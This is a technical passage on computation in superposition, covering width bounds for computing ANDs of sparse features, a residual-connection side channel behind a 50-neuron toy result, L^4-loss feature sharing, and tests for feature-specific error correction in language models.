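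The feature directions and the set of k active features are random. The unit for features i and j uses the probe wᵢ + wⱼ, which ideally gives the number of those two features that are active (0, 1 or 2). The threshold can be 3/2, the midpoint between 1 and 2, or whatever value works best. Success can mean that the probability of any wrong output approaches zero or, more strictly, that the expected number of wrong outputs approaches zero.

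| Standard | Threshold | Width when ln k is negligible beside ln m | Width for 50 active features out of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected errors approach zero | 3/2 | 16 k ln m | 14,200 |
| Chance of any error approaches zero | 3/2 | 8 k ln m | 13,000 |
| Expected errors approach zero | Best | 4 k ln m | 9,800 |
| Chance of any error approaches zero | Best | 2 k ln m | 9,300 |

The last column uses the full leading-order formulas. The four widths differ much less there, because ln 50 is more than a quarter of ln 1,000,000. If ln k grows as fast as ln m, all four widths agree to leading order.

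The 16 and the 8 both come from pairs with exactly one active feature. These should read 1, so an error of 1/2 makes the unit fire. The probe has length √2, so the typical error is √(2k/d), and the chance that it exceeds 1/2 is about exp(−d/(16k)). There are about km such pairs. Since ln k is negligible, the expected number of errors approaches zero once d exceeds 16k ln m.

Bounding the most extreme readings of single features is enough to rule out all errors. The largest false reading among the m inactive features is about √(2k ln(m)/d). Because there are only k active features, none of their readings differs from 1 by nearly as much. An AND with only one active feature therefore reads at most about 1 + √(2k ln(m)/d), which is below 3/2 once d exceeds 8k ln m.

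Between the two limits, errors are uncommon but come in large batches. With d = 12k ln m and a million features, a given active feature has roughly a 0.06 per cent chance of reading at least 1/4 too high. When it does, about 640 inactive features have false readings above 1/4, and each completes a wrong AND with it. Including smaller misreadings, active features cause about 2.6 errors each on average, although roughly 94 per cent cause none. As m grows, the average rises but the share of active features that cause any error shrinks, so those that do cause errors cause more of them.

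The errors come in batches because many ANDs share a feature. If no two ANDs shared a feature, their errors would be nearly independent and both standards would require the same width. Li and colleagues show the effect in a simulation with k = 1,024 and a 193-digit m. None of the 4,096 draws contained an error, although the expected number of errors was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹.

As with single features, a higher threshold reduces the required width. When ln k is negligible, the readout for a true AND is almost exactly 2, so we can raise the threshold to just below 2. This doubles the permitted error and divides the required width by four.

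Computing the ANDs directly still takes more width than reading the features. With 50 active features out of a million, the best threshold needs about 3,240 dimensions for single features and 9,300 for ANDs. The AND threshold needs more because it has to separate the two weakest active readings from the strongest active reading combined with the strongest inactive one. A network could save width by first reading every feature and then combining the clean on-off values, but it would need a unit for each of the million features. The outputs are also less sparse than the inputs. 50 active features produce 1,225 active ANDs, so a network that stored all of them for its next layer would soon run out of dimensions.

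### One hundred functions with fifty neurons

Training may not find the weights that a construction shows are possible. In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues introduced a small test, which *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) also uses. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons has to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, most of which are zero at any one time. If the functions don't share neurons, the best the layer can do is roughly to compute 50 of them perfectly and ignore the rest. For active inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, an ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained networks had a lower error than this, which looked like computation in superposition.

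Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to a side channel. The original network places the 100 inputs along random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. It also has a residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output. Because the directions overlap slightly, this connection leaks a little of each input into the outputs for the others. The setup is mathematically equivalent to training a plain layer on the target

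ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M contains the overlaps with their signs reversed.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. When they continued training a network without the M it had been trained with, its loss immediately returned to the 0.083 level. With random matrices in place of M, the loss fell as the typical size of the entries grew to about 0.03, then rose again. The neurons read and wrote almost entirely within the 50 directions in which I + M is largest, where I is the identity matrix.

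A rough calculation suggests why the leak helps. For positive inputs the target is (I + M)x, and 50 neurons can reproduce it in only 50 of the 100 dimensions. M makes the target larger in some directions and smaller in others, so the network loses little by covering only the large ones. Without M, all directions matter equally, so choosing among them gains nothing. If M is too large, the unwanted term Mx for negative inputs outweighs the benefit. Bhagat and colleagues built weights by hand from M alone. These weights also beat 0.083 but did not match the trained network, so part of the trained network's mechanism remains unexplained. Shi and colleagues note that the published curves come from single training runs.

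A different loss does produce sharing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and minimised the fourth power of the error. This loss heavily penalises ignoring half the functions, as it did neglected features in the networks of Borobia and colleagues. Their networks computed all 100 functions about equally well, with a loss 26 to 28 times lower than that of networks that handle only half. Every exponent they tried from 2.5 to 8 gave the same kind of solution, but with squared error the networks again learned 50 functions and ignored the other 50.

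They could also explain most of how the network works. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of ten to twelve inputs. The output weights nearly invert the input weights. To test this explanation, they moved the activity produced by one input to the neurons of another input with a set of the same size. The largest output was then always the second input's. A simplified network with only three adjustable numbers, plus the list of which neurons belong to which input, had a loss 1.13 times that of the trained network. Well-spread sets designed by hand did as well as the learned ones, so the exact choice of neurons matters little.

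These sets resemble the random subsets in the construction by Hänni and colleagues, but they emerged from training alone. The resemblance is limited because the task uses continuous values and the network has a single layer and no clean-up step. The network also handles interference by outputting values that are too low, at about 81 per cent of their true size according to Shi and colleagues.

A network trained on squared error can still use the same neuron to help compute several outputs. Elhage and colleagues had earlier found this in networks trained to output absolute values. Those networks applied a ReLU to their outputs, which removed negative interference, whereas the 50-neuron network has no ReLU on its outputs.

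### Signs of error correction in language models

If language models compute in superposition over many layers, they should suppress small errors much as the clean-up layers do. In 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel found an early hint of this when small changes to GPT-2's activations barely affected its output. Hänni and colleagues called this weak evidence, since a network could be insensitive to small changes for many reasons. If the reason is error correction for features, the network should respond more strongly to a push along one feature's direction than to an equal push spread over several.

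In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. To get candidate feature directions, they averaged the differences in activations between paired prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then turned an early layer's activation vector towards one of these directions, or towards a mixture of two, and found the angle at which a late layer's activations changed by more than a set amount.

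Let a and b be the two parts of a mixed push that just reaches this limit, and let a₁ and b₁ be the pushes needed along each direction alone. They fitted the exponent p in

(a/a₁)ᵖ + (b/b₁)ᵖ = 1.

If p is 2, the boundary is an ellipse, and the two directions are no more special than any others in their plane. If the response has this form across the whole space, it can single out at most d directions, which is too few for superposition. If p is above 2, mixtures have to be pushed further than single directions, as error correction would require.

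Across the models, p was about 2.3 for the concept directions. It was lower, but still above 2, for the directions of a sparse autoencoder and for directions chosen to have the greatest effect on later layers. It was about 2 for random directions and principal components. In a toy model with built-in error correction and known features, p was above 2 along the true feature directions and fell towards 2 as the test directions moved away from them.

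The effect in language models is small. With p = 2.3 and two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture has to be about 5 per cent larger than a push along either one to have the same effect. If the model ignored everything below a separate threshold for each feature, the difference would be 41 per cent. The test compares a limited number of directions, and a network with fewer features than neurons could treat those directions as special too. The test therefore supports selective error correction but does not show that the models compute more features than they have neurons.
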